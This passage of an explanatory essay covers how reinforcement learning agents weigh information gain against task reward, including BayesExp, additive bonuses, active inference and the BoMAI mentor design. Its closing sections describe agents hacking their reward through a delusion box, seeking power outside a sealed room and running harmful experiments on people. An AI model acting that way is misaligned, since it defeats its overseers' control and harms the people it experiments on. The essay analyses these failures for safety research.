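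The theorem also requires precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* by Bradley and Steele shows that it does not hold under the plausible decision rules for agents with imprecise beliefs.

Outside such cases, an agent that plans well already values information correctly for its goal, judged by its own prior. The usual reason to add an information term is that real agents plan badly or have poor priors. Even AIXI explores too little to recover from a bad prior, and Leike and Hutter attribute this to its giving more weight to the present than the future.

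### Taking turns

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. At each step, it calculates how much it would expect to learn from the best information-seeking policy. If this exceeds a threshold ε, it follows that policy for several steps. Otherwise, it pursues reward for one step.

A burst covers all but a fraction ε of the weight that the agent gives to the future. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, a burst lasts 230 steps when ε is 0.1 and 459 steps when ε is 0.01.

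The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties. But if it fell too fast, the agent might spend too much time exploring. With this discount, a threshold of 1/√t at step t falls slowly enough for the theorem, but 1/t falls too fast. Under these conditions, BayesExp spends a shrinking share of its time exploring, and its average shortfall from the best possible value approaches zero in every computable environment. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) also proves worst-case limits on how much experience a combination of this kind needs.

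The exploration is still unsafe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that BayesExp, among other agents, would end up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Adding the two together

A simpler method is to add information to the task reward:

total = task reward + λ × information gain,

where λ is the number of points that one bit is worth. If both parts depend only on the history, their sum is an ordinary utility function.

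Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step by working in a factory or learn 0.5 bits per step by reading in a library. If λ is 3, so that each bit is worth 3 points, reading is worth 1.5 points per step and the agent reads. It will go to work only when reading provides less than a third of a bit per step, which may never happen if new books keep arriving.

Suppose λ falls steadily from 3 to 0 over 900 steps. After step 300, λ is below 2 and reading is worth less than 1 point, so the agent goes to work even if it could still learn plenty in the library. By then it may have learned all it needs for the job. If it hasn't, λ fell too fast, and if the factory later changes, the agent will have little extra incentive to learn about the change.

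A fixed weight does less harm if there is a limit on what the agent can learn. An agent that expects to learn at most B bits in its lifetime will never give up more than λB points of expected task reward. In the 100-tile maze, B was 6.64 bits, so with λ at 10 the agent would give up at most 66.4 points, less than the dispenser gives on average per step. This limit doesn't apply if the bonus measures surprisal, or if the prior has infinite entropy.

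#### Recent designs

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most methods use a fixed weight that researchers tune by hand, and that a badly chosen weight can make an agent do worse than it would by pursuing the task alone. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) uses such a fixed weight for vehicles exploring unfamiliar places. Its bonus measures how much each observation changes the agent's beliefs about its current situation, so it could also reward watching random events, like the rolls of the die under the cup.

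*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that plays a series of matches with hidden rules and hidden relics, and gets a bonus for becoming less uncertain about either. The weight on this bonus falls by the same amount after each match, so the agent has more reason to investigate in early matches and more reason to use what it has learned in later ones.

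Another problem is that an agent planning several steps ahead may count the same information twice. *CIG* (2026) addresses this by calculating the gain from each step given both the agent's past data and the earlier steps of the plan, so a second look at the same unfamiliar room adds less than the first.

In *MaxInfoRL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) let the training algorithm set the weight, λ. The algorithm raises λ when the agent explores less than a slowly updated copy of its own policy would, and lowers it when the agent explores more. They tested this on simulated tasks, such as swinging a pendulum upright, with a penalty for large movements that can lead agents to do nothing. Their agent did best, and effectively solved the pendulum task within 10,000 steps. Adding a curiosity bonus with a fixed weight worked poorly, as did another self-adjusting method, whose weight on curiosity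 soon fell to zero.

These results show that an information term can help an agent find a good policy for a task, but not that information is worth having for its own sake. Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, propose a similar objective for robots that have to diagnose their own faults. A robot with a loose wheel may be unable to tell whether it is in the wrong place or its wheel is broken, and a few test movements could let it find out. In one simulation of a walking robot, hiding some sensor readings reduced performance by 19% and changing the robot's dynamics reduced it by 27%, but the two together reduced it by 77%. These figures do not show how well information-seeking solves the problem.

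Another option is to count only information that matters to the task. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure based on how uncertain the agent is about the value of the best policies. This measure gives the agent more reason to explore where rewards are high. The second test of the pump would presumably score low on it.

### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, combines information and preferences without an explicit weight. An agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

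G = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of log₂ P(o)).

The information gain is about the hidden state of the world. P(o) describes preferences rather than beliefs, and gives higher probabilities to observations the agent would like to make. Expressing preferences as probabilities, which is also how a utility function is turned into a code, puts both terms in bits.

The designer still sets the weight by deciding how sharply P distinguishes good observations from bad ones. Suppose the machine can either keep the factory running or stop it for a perfect test of the pump, which provides 0.469 bits of information. The machine has no preference about the test result.

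| Preference for a running factory | G if it keeps running (bits) | G if it stops to test (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| P(running) = 0.9, P(stopped) = 0.1 | **0.152** | 2.853 |
| P(running) = 0.55, P(stopped) = 0.45 | 0.862 | **0.683** |

The machine prefers a running factory in both cases, but stops for the test only if that preference is weak.

### Letting a person explore

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use information gain to decide who acts. Their agent, BoMAI, works in episodes. Before each one, it calculates how much it would expect to learn, about the world and about a human mentor's way of acting, if the mentor chose the actions. The mentor takes over for the episode with probability

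min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant. If η is 0.5 and the expected gain is 0.4, the mentor has a 20% chance of taking over. Otherwise BoMAI tries to maximise its reward for that episode.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of BoMAI exploring, which it does by handing control to its mentor, tends to zero. The information that BoMAI expects to gain in an episode is at least the chance of exploring times the expected gain from exploring, and this product is proportional to the square of the chance. Because BoMAI's prior has finite entropy, it can learn only a finite amount, so the squares must have a finite expected sum. This does not guarantee that BoMAI will ever stop calling on the mentor. If the chance of exploring in episode i were i^−0.6, the squares would have a finite sum but the chances would not, so the mentor would keep returning at longer and longer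 intervals.

They also prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its hypotheses include the truth about both the world and the mentor. It can therefore learn without taking risks to explore, though the mentor may still make mistakes.

BoMAI never acts in order to gain information, so information is not one of its goals in this design. The proof that it eventually has no incentive to seek power outside its room depends on other features: the room is sealed, opening the door ends the episode, and the prior penalises hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. The proof also assumes that modelling the outside world takes extra memory. Like AIXI, BoMAI can't be built because it needs far too much computation.

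### Which failures survive

A mixture keeps the faults of its information measure. If the bonus is surprisal and λ is only 0.001, the agent still earns a point per frame by watching a screen of 1,000 random pixels, as much as it earns for a step of factory work. A bonus for compression progress would still reward the agent for building encryption devices.

In another example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or three of them one at a time. If the bonus is the total absolute change in the agent's credences, the four bits together earn 1.875 and the three separate bits earn 3. The agent therefore chooses to learn less, and a task reward that does not depend on those bits will not change that choice. Information gain ranks the two options correctly.

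Adding a task reward can also introduce a failure that the pure information-seeker did not have. Like a reward-seeker, an agent with a mixed objective could use a delusion box to fix its task reward at the maximum without blocking its other observations. As long as it protected the box, its task reward would stay the same whatever else it did, so it would otherwise act as a pure information maximiser.

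A mixture protects people only if its other term gives the agent a reason not to harm them. Suppose λ is 3 and the agent is considering the experiment that forces people to drink a suspect tea, which could provide up to 1 bit. The agent will probably leave them alone if the other term deducts 100 points for each person who falls ill, but it has no such reason if that term counts only factory output.

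Removing the information term would not prevent harmful experiments either, because an agent may run them to achieve another goal, as in Russell's example of the cure for cancer.
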